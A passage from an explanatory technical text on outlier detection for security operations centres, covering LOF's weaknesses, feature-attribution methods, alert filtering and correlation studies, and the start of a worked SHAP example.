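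However, the researchers came up with the football explanation themselves. LOF merges all the features into one distance at the first step, so the score doesn't show which feature made the distance large. Breunig and colleagues left that problem to future work.

### Attacks that keep each other company

Suppose the first example contains three near-identical attack flows, at 7, 7.1 and 7.2, instead of one. With k at 2, the nearest neighbours of each attack flow are the other two. Their scores are about 0.9, 1.3 and 0.9, although they lie as far from the ordinary points as the single attack that scored 3.0. This effect, which statisticians call masking, is how the near-identical probes of the SYN scan described earlier can get low scores.

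Raising k helps only within limits. At k = 3, the third neighbour of each of the three flows lies outside the group, so all three scores rise to 1.25. At k = 4, the scores fall to about 0.93, because the four ordinary points now have an attack flow among their own neighbours, which makes them look sparse too. Breunig and colleagues found the same pattern in a data set with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. Members of the smallest group were strong outliers for k between 10 and 35, and members of the middle group became outliers only from k = 45.

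"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" recommends computing LOF for a range of k and keeping the highest value, with the top of the range set to the size of the largest group that could still count as outliers. The LOF implementation in Weka, a widely used machine-learning package, searches from 10 to 40 by default. A scan of 1,000 ports produces far more than 40 near-identical flows, so the default range can miss it.

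A better remedy is to store a reference set of past traffic and score each new event against that set alone, so that events in a burst do not count as one another's neighbours. With 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the reference set, the three attack flows score 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1.

As with PCA, this works only if the reference set is free of attacks. If the three attack flows had been included by mistake, a fourth at 7.05 would score about 0.9 instead of 3.0. The reference set may also lack some harmless behaviour, such as a yearly audit, which will then look abnormal when it occurs. To interpret a LOF value, an analyst therefore needs to know which period the reference set covers and whether anyone checked it for attacks.

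### Finding the features responsible

The simplest way to find which features make an event stand out is to measure the gap between the event and its neighbours on each feature separately. Krenmayr and Goldstein (2023), in *Explainable Outlier Detection Using Feature Ranking*, average the absolute difference between the event and its k nearest neighbours on each feature, then rank the features by the result. Their method explains a simpler score than LOF, the average distance to the neighbours, but analysts can apply the same calculation to the neighbours that LOF used. If k is too large, the gaps show only how far the event lies from the average of all the data.

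They tested the ranking on web traffic from the KDD Cup 1999 data, with 620,098 normal records and 1,052 denial-of-service attacks. They compared it with rankings from two other detectors, a mixture of normal distributions and a neural network. All three detectors separated the attacks almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, and all gave high importance to the share of connections that went to the same service. The next most important feature was the number of connections to the destination host for the nearest-neighbour method, the share of connections going to different hosts for the neural network, and the number of bytes sent for the mixture model. The researchers concluded that a ranking depends on the detector.

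A more elaborate method searches for the combination of features that best separates the event from its neighbours. Dang, Micenková and colleagues (2013), in *Local Outlier Detection with Interpretation*, call theirs LODI. It starts with about 2k nearest points and removes those that sit loosely among the rest, since these may be other outliers or members of a different group. It then finds the direction w that maximises this ratio:

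(sum of squared distances from the event to its neighbours along w) / (sum of squared deviations of the neighbours from their own mean along w)

The event lies far from its neighbours along the direction w, while the neighbours stay close together. Each feature has a weight in w, and LODI reports features from the largest weight down until they cover a chosen share of the total, such as 80%.

The cleaning step removes other outliers from an outlier's nearest points, which can change the features that appear to explain it. In one illustration with three features, the weights before cleaning were about 52%, 44% and 5%, which pointed to the first two features. After cleaning, they were 3%, 46% and 51%, which correctly pointed to the last two. In a SOC, the nearest events to an attack may well be other steps of the same attack, so an uncleaned comparison could send the analyst to the wrong feature.

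Dang and colleagues tested LODI on 50,000 artificial events drawn from ten normal distributions, plus added outliers. In the hardest version, about 80% of the features in each group varied so widely that an outlier could not stand out on them. With 15 features, that left about three informative ones, and LODI selected 3.1 on average. A rival method from Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2009), *Outlier Detection in Axis-Parallel Subspaces of High Dimensional Data*, selected 8.4. It looks for features on which an event's neighbours agree and measures how far the event deviates on them. Selecting the right number of features does not prove that they were the right features, and the true ones were unknown for the real data sets in the study.

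Like PCA, LODI spreads the blame for an anomaly across features. In the earlier example, the big-packet flow had an average packet count and a byte count three standard deviations above the mean. The closest ordinary flows lie near (1.5, 1.5), so the gap is about 1.5 on each feature, and the direction that best separates the flow from them weights packets and bytes equally. The nearest neighbours are a misleading baseline here because they are the flows that come closest to matching the odd event on both features together.

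Vinh points out that one can search for the features that make any object most unusual, whether or not it is an outlier. A SOC could therefore run such a search on an alert from any detector, including for an event that LOF did not flag. The search would always return some features, even for an ordinary event, so an analyst would also need to see how unusual the event is on them.

### Choices that change the answer

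Changing the number of neighbours, k, changes both the score and the list of neighbours used to explain it. In the first example, moving k from 2 to 3 lowers the score of point 7 from 3.0 to about 2.0. Breunig and colleagues showed that LOF can both rise and fall as k grows. With k below 10, some points in evenly spread data can score well above 1, so they advised using a k of at least 10. They found that 10 to 20 generally worked well as the lower end of the range of k values.

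Scaling matters as much here as it does for PCA. Suppose one machine sends 1,500 bytes and contacts 40 ports, while a typical one sends 1,200 bytes and contacts two. The distance between them on the raw numbers is 302, and the byte count alone would give 300, so the 38 extra ports, which are the sign of a scan, add almost nothing. Rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 fixes this but creates another weakness. If one reference flow carried a gigabyte, a megabyte flow becomes 0.001 and a kilobyte flow becomes 0.000001, so the difference between them almost disappears.

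Port numbers raise a further problem because they are only labels. Port 443 carries encrypted web traffic and port 445 carries Windows file sharing, yet a distance calculation puts them two units apart. Port 8443, a common alternative for encrypted web traffic, is 8,000 units from 443. The usual solution gives each port its own feature, equal to 1 if the flow used that port and 0 if it did not, so that any two different ports are equally far apart. But if the software then standardises those features, the feature for a port that appears in one reference flow in 10,000 will be about 100 whenever a flow uses that port. That feature will outweigh all the others, and LOF will in effect be a detector of rare ports.

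Adding features also makes a neighbourhood less meaningful. Aggarwal notes in *Outlier Analysis* (2013) that in high-dimensional data all pairs of points are almost equally far apart. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and an event is five standard deviations from the mean on one of them. With two features, the event lies about 2.6 times as far from a typical event as typical events lie from each other. With 50 features, it lies only 11% farther, because ordinary differences on the other 49 features make up most of the distance.

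In Dang and colleagues' tests on 50-feature data, LOF's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.83 and then 0.76 as the share of uninformative features rose from 40% to 60% and then 80%. LOF declined even though they reported its best result over k from 10 to 40. LODI's AUROC stayed at 0.96 or above throughout. Having many uninformative features may also partly explain why LOF did worse than PCA on the security data in the eX2 study.

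### A score without a fixed scale

There is no general LOF threshold above which an event deserves attention. The most unusual footballer in Breunig and colleagues' data scored 1.87, while the most unusual player in an ice hockey data set scored 6.0. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2011) add in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* that the same value can mean different degrees of abnormality even within one data set. They plotted the LOF scores of a simple data set with one normal cluster and some scattered outliers, and found no gap between the normal points' scores and the outliers' scores where a threshold could go.

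The denominator is the cause. If the attack stays at 7 but the four reference points move closer together, to 3.000, 3.001, 3.002 and 3.003, the attack is still about 4 away from its nearest neighbour, but its score jumps from 3.0 to about 2,665. If the reference points are exact duplicates, their density is infinite and so is the attack's LOF. Breunig and colleagues suggested counting only neighbours at distinct positions to avoid this. Network traffic contains many near-duplicates, such as the reports from a device that sends its status every minute. A harmless change in one of those reports could score higher than a real attack on a busier, more varied part of the network.

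One remedy is to rescale the scores. Kriegel and colleagues subtract 1 from each LOF and set negative results to zero, so that ordinary events score about 0, and then map the results to a range from 0 to 1. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2009) had earlier designed LoOP (local outlier probabilities) so that users could read its score directly as the probability that an event is an outlier.

LoOP measures the spread s(p) around each event as the square root of the average squared distance to its neighbours. It then calculates

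excess(p) = s(p) / (average of s(o) over the neighbours o) − 1

LoOP(p) = max(0, erf(excess(p) / (λ × √2 × R)))

R is the root mean square of the excess over the whole data set, erf is the error function used with the normal distribution, and λ is a setting, often 3, that controls how strict the score is.

In the first example, point 7 gets a LoOP score of 0.52 with λ = 3 and 0.71 with λ = 2. In the second example, point 34 gets 0.14 with λ = 3. These scores are easier to compare than raw LOF values, but they depend on λ, which the user sets, so they cannot be the probability of anything in the network. R also varies between data sets. In the second example, where nothing stands out much, point 0 gets 0.46 because it is at the end of the row. Like the outlier probability in eX2, a LoOP score does not give the chance that an event is an attack.

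### An industrial controller that names the attack

Recent systems tend to use LOF for detection and get their explanations elsewhere. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (Das, Werth and Morris, 2025) describes a detector that runs inside the small computers that control industrial equipment. It was tested on a simulated oil terminal loading tanker trucks. The detector computes 14 features from packet headers, such as packet size and the time between packets, and rescales them to between 0 and 1. PCA then compresses them to two components, which keep 98.7% of the variance. LOF compares each new observation with a baseline of 138,352 harmless ones.

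The researchers tried k from 5 to 24 and chose 10 because it missed the fewest attacks on one labelled data set. On a second set, LOF caught all 28,828 attack samples and raised 97 false alarms on 135,352 normal ones, a rate of 0.07%. Both sets came from the same loading operation and contained the same six attacks, so the result is little evidence of how well LOF would detect new kinds of attack. Controllers also exchange very regular messages, which suits a method that looks for departures from dense groups, so an office network would be much harder.

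When LOF flags an observation, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) assigns it to one of the six attacks, such as eavesdropping, false sensor readings or a flood of traffic. The forest uses five of the original features and was right 97.4% of the time on held-out samples and 97.0% on the other data set. Its label names a behaviour for operators, much as a signature does, and the system uses the label to block the sender of a flood. But because the forest can only choose among these six attacks, it would also give one of their names to a seventh kind of attack and to each of LOF's false alarms. The label also comes from a second model with different inputs, so it does not explain why LOF flagged the observation. To investigate that, an operator could still look up the 14 original features of the observation and its ten neighbours, which remain available after the compression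 by PCA.

### LOF against two other detectors

Das and colleagues tested LOF on one setting that suited it. Alhajahmad compared it with two other methods on two data sets and found that its performance varied enormously. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each event stands alone, and treats events that need few splits as anomalies. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around normal traffic. All three methods learned only from harmless traffic, and LOF used a k of 20. These are the results without PCA:

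| Data set | Method | Attacks caught | F1 | Harmless events flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Isolation forest | 99.3% | 0.991 | 2.0% |
| NSL-KDD | LOF | 15.3% | 0.261 | 3.6% |
| NSL-KDD | One-class SVM | 99.9% | 0.995 | 2.0% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Isolation forest | 11.2% | 0.201 | about 1.9% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | LOF | 99.6% | 0.989 | about 12% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | One-class SVM | 63.6% | 0.776 | about 1.9% |

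The last column is calculated from the reported counts for the first data set and from the precision figures for the second. The second calculation assumes that a fifth of the harmless flows went into the test, as in the first data set.

The figures for NSL-KDD need caution. The record count in the paper is 815,997, while the standard NSL-KDD files hold about 148,500, so the data must have been something else or a much altered version. The SVM's F1 is also 0.85 in the paper's Turkish abstract but 0.995 in the English one. The CIC-IDS2017 test covered only traffic floods meant to knock a service offline, which are among the easier attacks to tell from normal use.

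LOF's F1 of 0.989 on that data is a poor guide to its false alarm rate, the most important number for a SOC. Attacks made up about 87% of the test events, so even a high false alarm rate barely lowered precision. On the earlier network of a million flows a day, flagging 12% of harmless traffic would produce about 120,000 false alarms a day.

LOF's lack of a fixed scale probably explains part of that rate. Alhajahmad set the other two methods to treat about 2% of the training traffic as abnormal, but lists no such setting for LOF. The study used the scikit-learn software library, where LOF by default flags every event that scores above 1.5. If that default applied, the same cut-off flagged 3.6% of harmless events in one data set and about 12% in the other.

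Alhajahmad suggests that LOF did well on the floods because they form dense clusters. But in the mode used, the software compares each event only with the harmless training flows, so how close the attacks are to one another doesn't affect the score. LOF more likely did well because the flood flows lie far from any tight group of harmless ones.

The study also used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that queries a detector with altered inputs, to attribute LOF's scores to features. The top features for the floods were the average size of the data segments sent, the shortest gap between packets, the smallest packet length and the duration of the flow, all plausible signs of a flood. Their average attributions ranged from about 940 to 1,210, whereas an ordinary event has a LOF score of 1. Near-identical reference flows would produce values that large, and a few events with extremely high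 scores could dominate the average. The ranking also combines many events, so an analyst could not use it to tell whether segment size or timing had mattered for a particular alert.

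## Can outlier scores and alert correlation remove false alarms without hiding attacks?

An outlier score can also help a SOC that keeps its noisy detector. The software scores the detector's alerts rather than the traffic, comparing each new alert with past ones on features such as the rule that fired and the machine it concerned. It may then suppress the alert so that no analyst sees it, move it up or down the queue, or group it with related alerts so that an analyst reads them as one case. Unlike suppression, ranking deletes nothing, but if a team has time for only the top quarter of the queue, nobody reads the rest.

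### What a shorter queue costs

On the network of a million flows a day described earlier, the detector raised 1,000 false alarms and 95 real alerts. A filter that removes 80% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real alerts would leave 200 false alarms and about 85 real alerts. Analysts would then read 285 alerts at 30% precision instead of 1,095 at 9%. At five minutes per alert, the work would fall from 91 hours to 24. The filter would also hide about ten real alerts, and if each came from a separate attack, analysts would miss about ten attacks a day that the detector had caught.

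The effect on precision depends on one ratio:

odds after filtering = odds before × (share of real alerts kept / share of false alarms kept)

Here the odds before filtering are 95 to 1,000 and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so the odds after filtering are about 43 to 100. A filter that deleted 80% of all alerts at random would shorten the queue even more, but its ratio would be 1, so precision would not change.

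| False alarms removed | Real alerts kept | Alerts left | Precision | Real alerts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (at random) | 20% | 219 | 9% | 76 |
| 50% | 99% | 594 | 16% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 285 | 30% | 10 |
| 95% | 70% | 117 | 57% | 28 |
| 95% | 90% | 136 | 63% | 10 |

A workload figure therefore means little without the number of missed attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of triage by language models, reports both because a system that dismisses every alert creates no workload but misses every attack. The study also measures the share of dismissed alerts that are harmless. Almost any filter scores well on this measure when most alerts are false. In the example above, the share is 99%, but dismissing alerts at random would score 91%, because 91% of all the alerts were false.

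Analysts can still detect an intrusion that raises ten alerts if a filter removes one of them. However, an outlier filter gives similar scores to similar alerts, so if the ten are similar, it will tend to keep or drop them all.

### Rare alerts and malicious alerts

These filters assume that routine alerts are harmless and rare ones matter. This is reasonable in many SOCs, where benign triggers such as the outdated-Java alerts recur every day.

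The assumption fails when an attack resembles routine activity. If the organisation's own vulnerability scanner sets off the SYN scan rule every night, a filter that looks only at the rule and the target will treat an intruder's scan as routine too. Adding the source address as a feature would separate the two, unless the intruder has taken over the scanner. Attack attempts can also be common. In the Illinois logs, failed attempts made up 27% of all alerts, so a filter that keeps only rare alerts would drop most of those attempts. Many SOCs would welcome that, but some want to know who is trying to attack them.

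Outlier scores can also rank harmless events above attacks. A new printer can raise alerts of a kind not previously recorded, and each will look more suspicious than an attack that uses an ordinary login. Rarity was also weak evidence of an attack in the eX2 tests, where only two of the 100 most unusual accounts were confirmed takeovers.

The baseline may also contain attacks, and anyone who can influence the baseline traffic can weaken the filter. For example, if an intruder has been in the network for two months and the filter learns from the past month, it will classify alerts caused by the intruder as routine.

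### Two million alerts from one organisation

Simidžioski's 2020 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *An Unsupervised Approach for False Alarm Filtering in Rule-based NIDS*, tested four outlier methods on alerts from a large, unnamed organisation. The alerts came from Snort, a rule-based detector running with default settings behind the firewall. Snort raised 2,059,759 alerts in about four weeks, and about 98% of them were false.

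Simidžioski first tried a simpler remedy, checking each alert against a scan of the network's known weaknesses. An attack on a flaw that the target doesn't have can usually wait. But only about 7% of the alerts and 5.5% of the scan's findings carried a reference to a known vulnerability, and no alert matched a finding on the same machine.

The outlier methods used three features of each alert: the rule that fired, the destination address and the destination port. The software replaced each value with its share of past alerts, so rarer values got lower numbers. A rule that had produced 40% of past alerts became 0.4, and one that had never fired became 0. Simidžioski picked these three features because they were the most closely related to the true labels, so the approach needed some labelled alerts even though the outlier methods did not.

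LOF and the isolation forest work as described earlier. The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) adds up how rare each feature value is on its own. The cluster-based local outlier factor (CBLOF) sorts alerts into clusters and measures how far each alert lies from a large cluster. All four methods learned from the first three quarters of the data and ran on the last quarter, a full week that included an exploit of Heartbleed (a flaw in widely used encryption software), Trojan infections and an exploit kit. The table gives the strictest setting at which each method caught every real alert. LOF never caught them all, so its row shows the result it gave at all settings.

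| Method | Real alerts missed | False alarms kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 10.5% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Isolation forest | 0% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| HBOS | 0% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| CBLOF | 0% | 17.3% | 1.4% |
| Average of the last three | 0% | 5.4% | 4.4% |

Removing about 95% of false alarms without missing a real one is a strong result, but analysts would still have a lot of work. The reported rates imply about 570 real alerts among some 230,000 that week, or one in 400. Filtering leaves about 13,000 alerts, with 22 false ones for every real one. That is roughly 1,850 alerts a day, which would take 154 hours to read at five minutes each.

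LOF had the highest precision in the table, but it was the only method that hid real alerts, about 60 of them, so Simidžioski left it out of the combined score. A SOC that compared filters by precision alone would have chosen it. LOF's results did not change with the threshold, probably because most past alerts had exact copies. With only three features, an alert either sits among its copies and scores about 1 or lies outside them and scores far higher, so moving the threshold between those scores changes nothing.

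The other methods had the opposite problem. CBLOF missed 99.7% of the real alerts at its two strictest settings. The combined score missed none with a cut-off of 0.5 but 99.7% with a cut-off of 0.6. Simidžioski could see this jump because the test alerts had labels, but a SOC filtering new alerts could not.

The safe cut-off also differed between data sets. Simidžioski repeated the test on one day of alerts from another part of the same network, with three staged attacks, and on a public set of simulated traffic. The strictest safe cut-offs were 0.7 and 0.4, respectively. Using 0.4 everywhere would have kept every real alert in all three sets while removing 91%, 95% and 84% of the false alarms, but nobody could have known to pick 0.4 without the third set.

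The choice of baseline mattered as much as the method. When the combined filter learned from seven days of alerts, 3% of a working day's alerts got through. When it learned from a single weekend day, 28% did, because ordinary office activity looked new. Networks change, so Simidžioski proposed retraining the filter whenever more than 10% of alerts get through, but acknowledges that a large scan or flood could push the share above 10%, causing the filter to retrain on the attack and learn to treat it as harmless.

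### What four analysts did with filtered queues

The Delft tests did not involve analysts. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) compared three ways of ranking alerts and then gave some of the resulting queues to working analysts. They used 74,909 alerts from a telecommunications operator in Indonesia, each with an analyst's verdict. Half were threats, a far higher share than in the Delft data.

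One ranking came from an isolation forest and another from an autoencoder, a neural network that rebuilds its input and whose reconstruction error works much like PCA's. Both models used seven features: the class the SIEM gave the alert, the alert's direction, the time of day as two numbers, and three yes-or-no facts about the hosts and the login. The third ranking came from reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which alerts to escalate.

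The isolation forest and the autoencoder had AUROCs of about 0.71, clearly better than chance, but the SIEM's class alone reached 0.995, almost reproducing the analysts' verdicts. When Ghifiardi and Rachman removed that class from the models' features, and with it an existing judgement about which alerts were dangerous, the AUROCs fell to 0.41 and 0.43, worse than guessing. The share of harmless alerts in the top-ranked groups rose from 4% to 88% for the isolation forest and from under 1% to 87% for the autoencoder.

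The SIEM's class may reflect earlier verdicts, for example if staff revise the rules each year to match what analysts escalate. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend auditing for this before deploying the system. The filters also failed when they were moved to a government health agency with a different SIEM, where several features had no proper equivalent. There, 61% and 63% of the alerts the filters selected were threats, compared with 66% of all the agency's alerts.

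The analyst study used four queues of alerts, with the scores and verdicts removed. Four of the operator's analysts marked each alert as escalate, dismiss or needs more information, making 13,798 valid decisions in total. One queue held alerts that both the isolation forest and the reinforcement learning policy had ranked highly. Another was a random sample of alerts that neither had picked.

| Queue | Threats in queue | Analyst | Alerts judged | Escalated | Precision of escalations | Threats caught |
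|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 37.7% | 2 | 826 | 6.1% | 1.000 | 16% |
| Isolation forest | 37.7% | 3 | 769 | 14.3% | 1.000 | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.3% | 1 | 3,027 | 74.1% | 0.585 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.3% | 3 | 3,027 | 43.3% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Shared picks | 39.6% | 4 | 149 | 14.8% | 0.727 | 27% |
| Random sample | 49.6% | 1 | 2,000 | 62.2% | 0.797 | 99.9% |
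| Random sample | 49.6% | 2 | 2,000 | 17.2% | 0.139 | 5% |
| Random sample | 49.6% | 4 | 2,000 | 24.2% | 0.513 | 25% |

Ghifiardi and Rachman mainly compare precision on the shared picks (0.727) with precision on the random sample (0.621, pooled across three analysts). The 0.727 comes from one analyst, who escalated 22 alerts, was right about 16, and missed the other 43 of the 59 threats in that queue. With so few escalations, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 87%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.42), but Ghifiardi and Rachman estimate that the test had only about an 18% chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement if there was one.

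All three filtered queues contained a smaller share of threats than the random sample did, which is a bigger problem for the filters than the small sample size. An analyst who escalated every alert would have done better on the random sample. Ghifiardi and Rachman also do not explain why only 39.6% of the alerts in the shared queue were threats, when they report elsewhere in the paper that alerts picked by both methods were threats 100% of the time.

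The three analysts who read the random sample disagreed widely. Analyst 1 escalated about 1,244 of the 2,000 alerts and analyst 2 about 344, and their agreement was no better than chance. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, or little more than a second per alert. The analysts must have judged alerts in bulk by type, so the study shows little about how they would decide if they had time to investigate.

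The disagreement still matters for filters, because researchers use analysts' verdicts to train and grade them. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a recent system that imitates analysts' past actions, closing alerts they would have closed and escalating the critical ones. If two analysts in the same SOC differ as much as analysts 1 and 2, such a system's decisions will depend heavily on whose actions it learned from.

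### How correlation builds a group

Scoring each alert on its own ignores the fact that an attack usually raises several. Alert correlation links them, generally in five steps:

1. Convert every alert to a common form with its time, its rule, and the addresses and ports at both ends.
2. Compare each new alert with recent ones and give each pair a link strength.
3. Add the alert to the group that contains its strongest link, or start a new group if no link is strong enough.
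4. Describe each group as a whole, for example how long it lasted and in what order the rules fired.
5. Score the group, and give that score to every alert in it.

*A New Metric for Prioritising Intrusion Alerts Using Correlation and Outlier Analysis* (Shittu, Healing and colleagues, 2014) used LOF for the last step. The strength of the link between two alerts is a weighted average of three similarities. Closeness in time has a weight of 0.25 and equals 1 / (1 + eᵗ), where t is the gap between the alerts divided by 30 minutes. A shared destination port has a weight of 0.15 and counts as 1 or 0. Address similarity depends on how many leading bits two addresses share. The software compares source with source and destination with destination (weight 0.35), then each source with the other alert's destination (weight 0.25), and uses whichever match is closer.

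Suppose an alert reports an attempt by 10.0.0.99 to exploit port 445 on the server at 10.0.0.100. Six minutes later, another alert reports that 10.0.0.100 has tried the same port on 10.0.0.101. The time similarity is 0.45 and the port similarity is 1. The server is the target of one alert and the source of the other, so the crossed comparison of addresses is closer, at about 0.95 if the two pairs are averaged. The link strength is

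(0.25 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 1) / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.77

The threshold is 0.7, so the software links the alerts. The link suggests to an analyst that an intruder may have taken over the server and moved on to the next machine. If the second alert had concerned a different port, the strength would have been 0.54 and the software would not have linked the alerts, although intruders often change methods once they are inside.

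Shittu and colleagues compared groups by the average gap between alerts, the total duration, the share of alerts that came from outside, and the number of changes needed to turn one group's chain of rules into another's. They then used LOF to score how far each group was from its ten nearest neighbours, divided each score by the highest in the set, and kept the groups that scored above one half.

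Dividing by the highest score makes whether a group is kept depend on that day's most unusual group. If that group scores 10, a group that scores 4 is removed, even though its surroundings are far sparser than its neighbours'. If the highest score is only 1.8, an ordinary group that scores 1 is kept.

The method was tested on one day of a simulated attack on a web server. Of that day's 3,226 alerts, 649 were false, so most were real, which is rare in a SOC. The method kept about 72% of the real alerts, and almost none of the alerts it kept were false. It gave a low priority to the many groups of servers pinging one another and the highest priority to the attack on the web server. An earlier metric kept 95% of the real alerts and removed roughly 80% of the false ones. It let through more false alarms than the new method but hid about 130 real alerts instead of about 720.

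When the researchers ran LOF on individual alerts instead of groups, every alert it prioritised was a false alarm. The attack's alerts probably looked ordinary because there were so many similar ones, which is the masking problem again. Grouping turned hundreds of similar alerts into a few unusual cases.

The improvement depends on how well the alerts are grouped. When Shittu and colleagues lowered the threshold for linking alerts to between 0.2 and 0.3, their method grouped unrelated alerts together and the ranking became much worse. They also warned that outliers may not correspond to real attacks.

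### Opposite assumptions about stray alerts

*Featureless Discovery of Correlated and False Intrusion Alerts* (Kidmose, Stevanovic and colleagues, 2020) reverses the usual assumption by treating an alert that resembles no others as a false alarm, on the reasoning that a real incident raises many related alerts. The researchers, at Aalborg University and the toy maker LEGO, wanted to avoid choosing features by hand, so their software reads each alert as plain text. In one version, a neural network learns from pairs of alerts whether they came from the same incident, and places related alerts close together. A clustering algorithm then groups the alerts and discards any that fit no group.

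On simulated traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, the network cut the number of items to review by about two thirds and missed 6.1% of incidents. Its accuracy on single alerts was 40%, lower than the 44% it would have got by calling every alert false. Kidmose and colleagues argue that a SOC manager would care more about the smaller workload. But they calculated the miss rate by assuming that an analyst reads one random alert from each group and always identifies the incident correctly. The analysts in the European SOC described earlier gave the right cause in only 39% of their explanations.

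Simidžioski also used simulated traffic from the Canadian institute and got useful results by keeping the rare alerts. Both assumptions can work because attacks differ in how many alerts they raise. A password-guessing attack can raise hundreds of similar alerts, while an intruder with a stolen password may raise only one. Kidmose and colleagues' method would discard that single alert, and a rarity filter would discard the repeated ones once they had become part of its baseline.

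### What a sequence shows that a score cannot

*DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how a group of alerts can reveal an attack. An employee clicks a link in a phishing email, and malicious software infects the machine. The detectors raise four events: a visit to a recently registered domain, a download from a site with a self-signed certificate, a compressed ("packed") program, and regular connections to an outside server. Each could be innocent. The domain could be a start-up's new website, the download site could be a developer's test server, the program could be compressed to save space, and the connections could be software checking for updates. Together and in that order, the four events suggest an infection.

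Combining events can give much stronger evidence of infection than any one event. Suppose one machine in 10,000 is infected on a given day and each of the four events is ten times as common on infected machines as on clean ones. One event raises the odds of infection only to about one in 1,000. If the events occurred independently, all four would raise the odds to about even. An analyst who saw only a single score for the group would not know that the download came before the connections, which is a lead to follow.

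This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. A software developer may visit new domains, use self-signed certificates, run packed programs and test automatic updates every week. On that person's laptop, the four events have one harmless cause, so the odds of an attack stay low.

The DeepCASE system learns such patterns from data. For each event, it looks at up to ten earlier events on the same machine within the past day. A neural network predicts the event from the earlier ones and learns to weight each by how much it helps the prediction. The system groups sequences in which the same earlier events carry similar weights. An analyst judges a sample from each group, and the system applies the verdict to later sequences that match. If the network cannot predict an event with enough confidence, or too few similar sequences exist, the system sends the case to the analyst, so unfamiliar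 activity is not discarded.

Van Ede and colleagues tested the system on 10.5 million events from 20 organisations over five months. In the first month, it sorted 94% of the sequences into 1,642 groups. In 1,404 of these, every sequence had the same risk level, but those groups held only two thirds of the sequences. An analyst who read only a few sequences from one of the other 238 groups could miss a more serious one.

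Over the following months, the system cut the analysts' workload by 91% and underrated the risk of fewer than 0.01% of the events it handled. A simple rule that suppresses repeats for a day cut the workload by 88% but underrated 1.3% of events. The system's low error rate is impressive, but it is a share of all events, and only about 0.4% of those were confirmed parts of attacks. If every underrated event had been part of an attack, the system could have underrated about 2% of the attack events.

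### Links are not causes

DeepCASE's weights show which earlier events helped to predict a later one, but not whether they caused it. An update check that runs on every machine each morning may predict many later events without causing any of them. Software that links alerts by shared addresses doesn't show causation either. In the earlier example, 10.0.0.100 might be a management server that contacts its neighbours on port 445 all day. The link strength would still be 0.77, whether or not the exploit attempt had worked.

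Some alerts are linked only by coincidence. Suppose a busy server raises ten false alarms a day at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the 30 minutes before a real alert is about 19%, and the chance for the 24 hours before it is almost 100%. Longer windows catch slower attacks, but they also group more unrelated alerts together.

Similar alerts can also lead software to confuse separate attacks. One of the two versions of Kidmose and colleagues' software never identified a particular flood attack, and 58% of the errors came from confusing it with a different flood two days later. A SOC would have to respond to each attack separately.

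Showing that one event caused another requires other records. Van Ede and colleagues point to systems such as NoDoze, which use logs of the processes on a machine to reconstruct the activity behind an alert. An analyst could use such a log to check whether the downloaded program opened the connections to the outside server. The method needs monitoring software on the machine, which network detectors and employees' own devices often don't provide. Without these records, the analyst should treat a group as a list of events worth checking together.

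### Correlation against a simple count

It is still hard to judge whether newer correlation methods would help in an ordinary SOC. Ndichu and colleagues found that the leading studies of correlation relied overwhelmingly on public benchmarks or simulations and included few tests in working SOCs. They recommend comparing every new method with a simple grouping of alerts.

*CT0* (2026) grouped 1,588,769 alerts from six environments by machine, rule and five-minute window, which produced 47,064 groups. A learned model then ranked the groups, on the assumption that analysts could review a quarter of them. The model's top quarter contained 6.0% of the attack groups. Choosing groups at random would have found about 25%, and ranking them only by the number of alerts in each found 42.4%.

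The model had little information, only the rule and a rough count of alerts, and just 181 distinct patterns remained after the software standardised the text. The success of the plain count also goes against the assumption that rare alerts matter most. If the count put the largest groups first, as seems likely, the attacks in this data produced many alerts, and a filter that favoured rare ones would have started with the wrong alerts.

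## How do SHAP and similar methods explain a single alert?

Filtering and correlation help an analyst decide which alerts to read, but the neural network's alert still shows only a score of 0.93. PCA and LOF can describe the event, but the network may have based its score on something else. A more direct way to explain the score is to change the event's features, run the altered event through the same detector and see how the score changes. If replacing the event's time-to-live with an ordinary value lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.2, the time-to-live mattered to this detector.

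Changing one feature at a time works badly when features matter in combination, and it does not define what counts as an ordinary value. The two best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, handle these problems in different ways. Later methods suit particular kinds of detector.

### The Shapley value of two features

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It applies the Shapley values described earlier to the detector's score, with the features as the players. With n features, the value of feature i is

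φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in expected score when feature i is added to S.

Suppose a detector uses only the time-to-live and the window size. A flow scores 0.1 on average with neither feature known, 0.2 with the time-to-live alone, 0.3 with the window size alone and 0.9 with both. There are two orders in which the features can arrive:

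| Order | Time-to-live adds | Window size adds |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live first | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Window size first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
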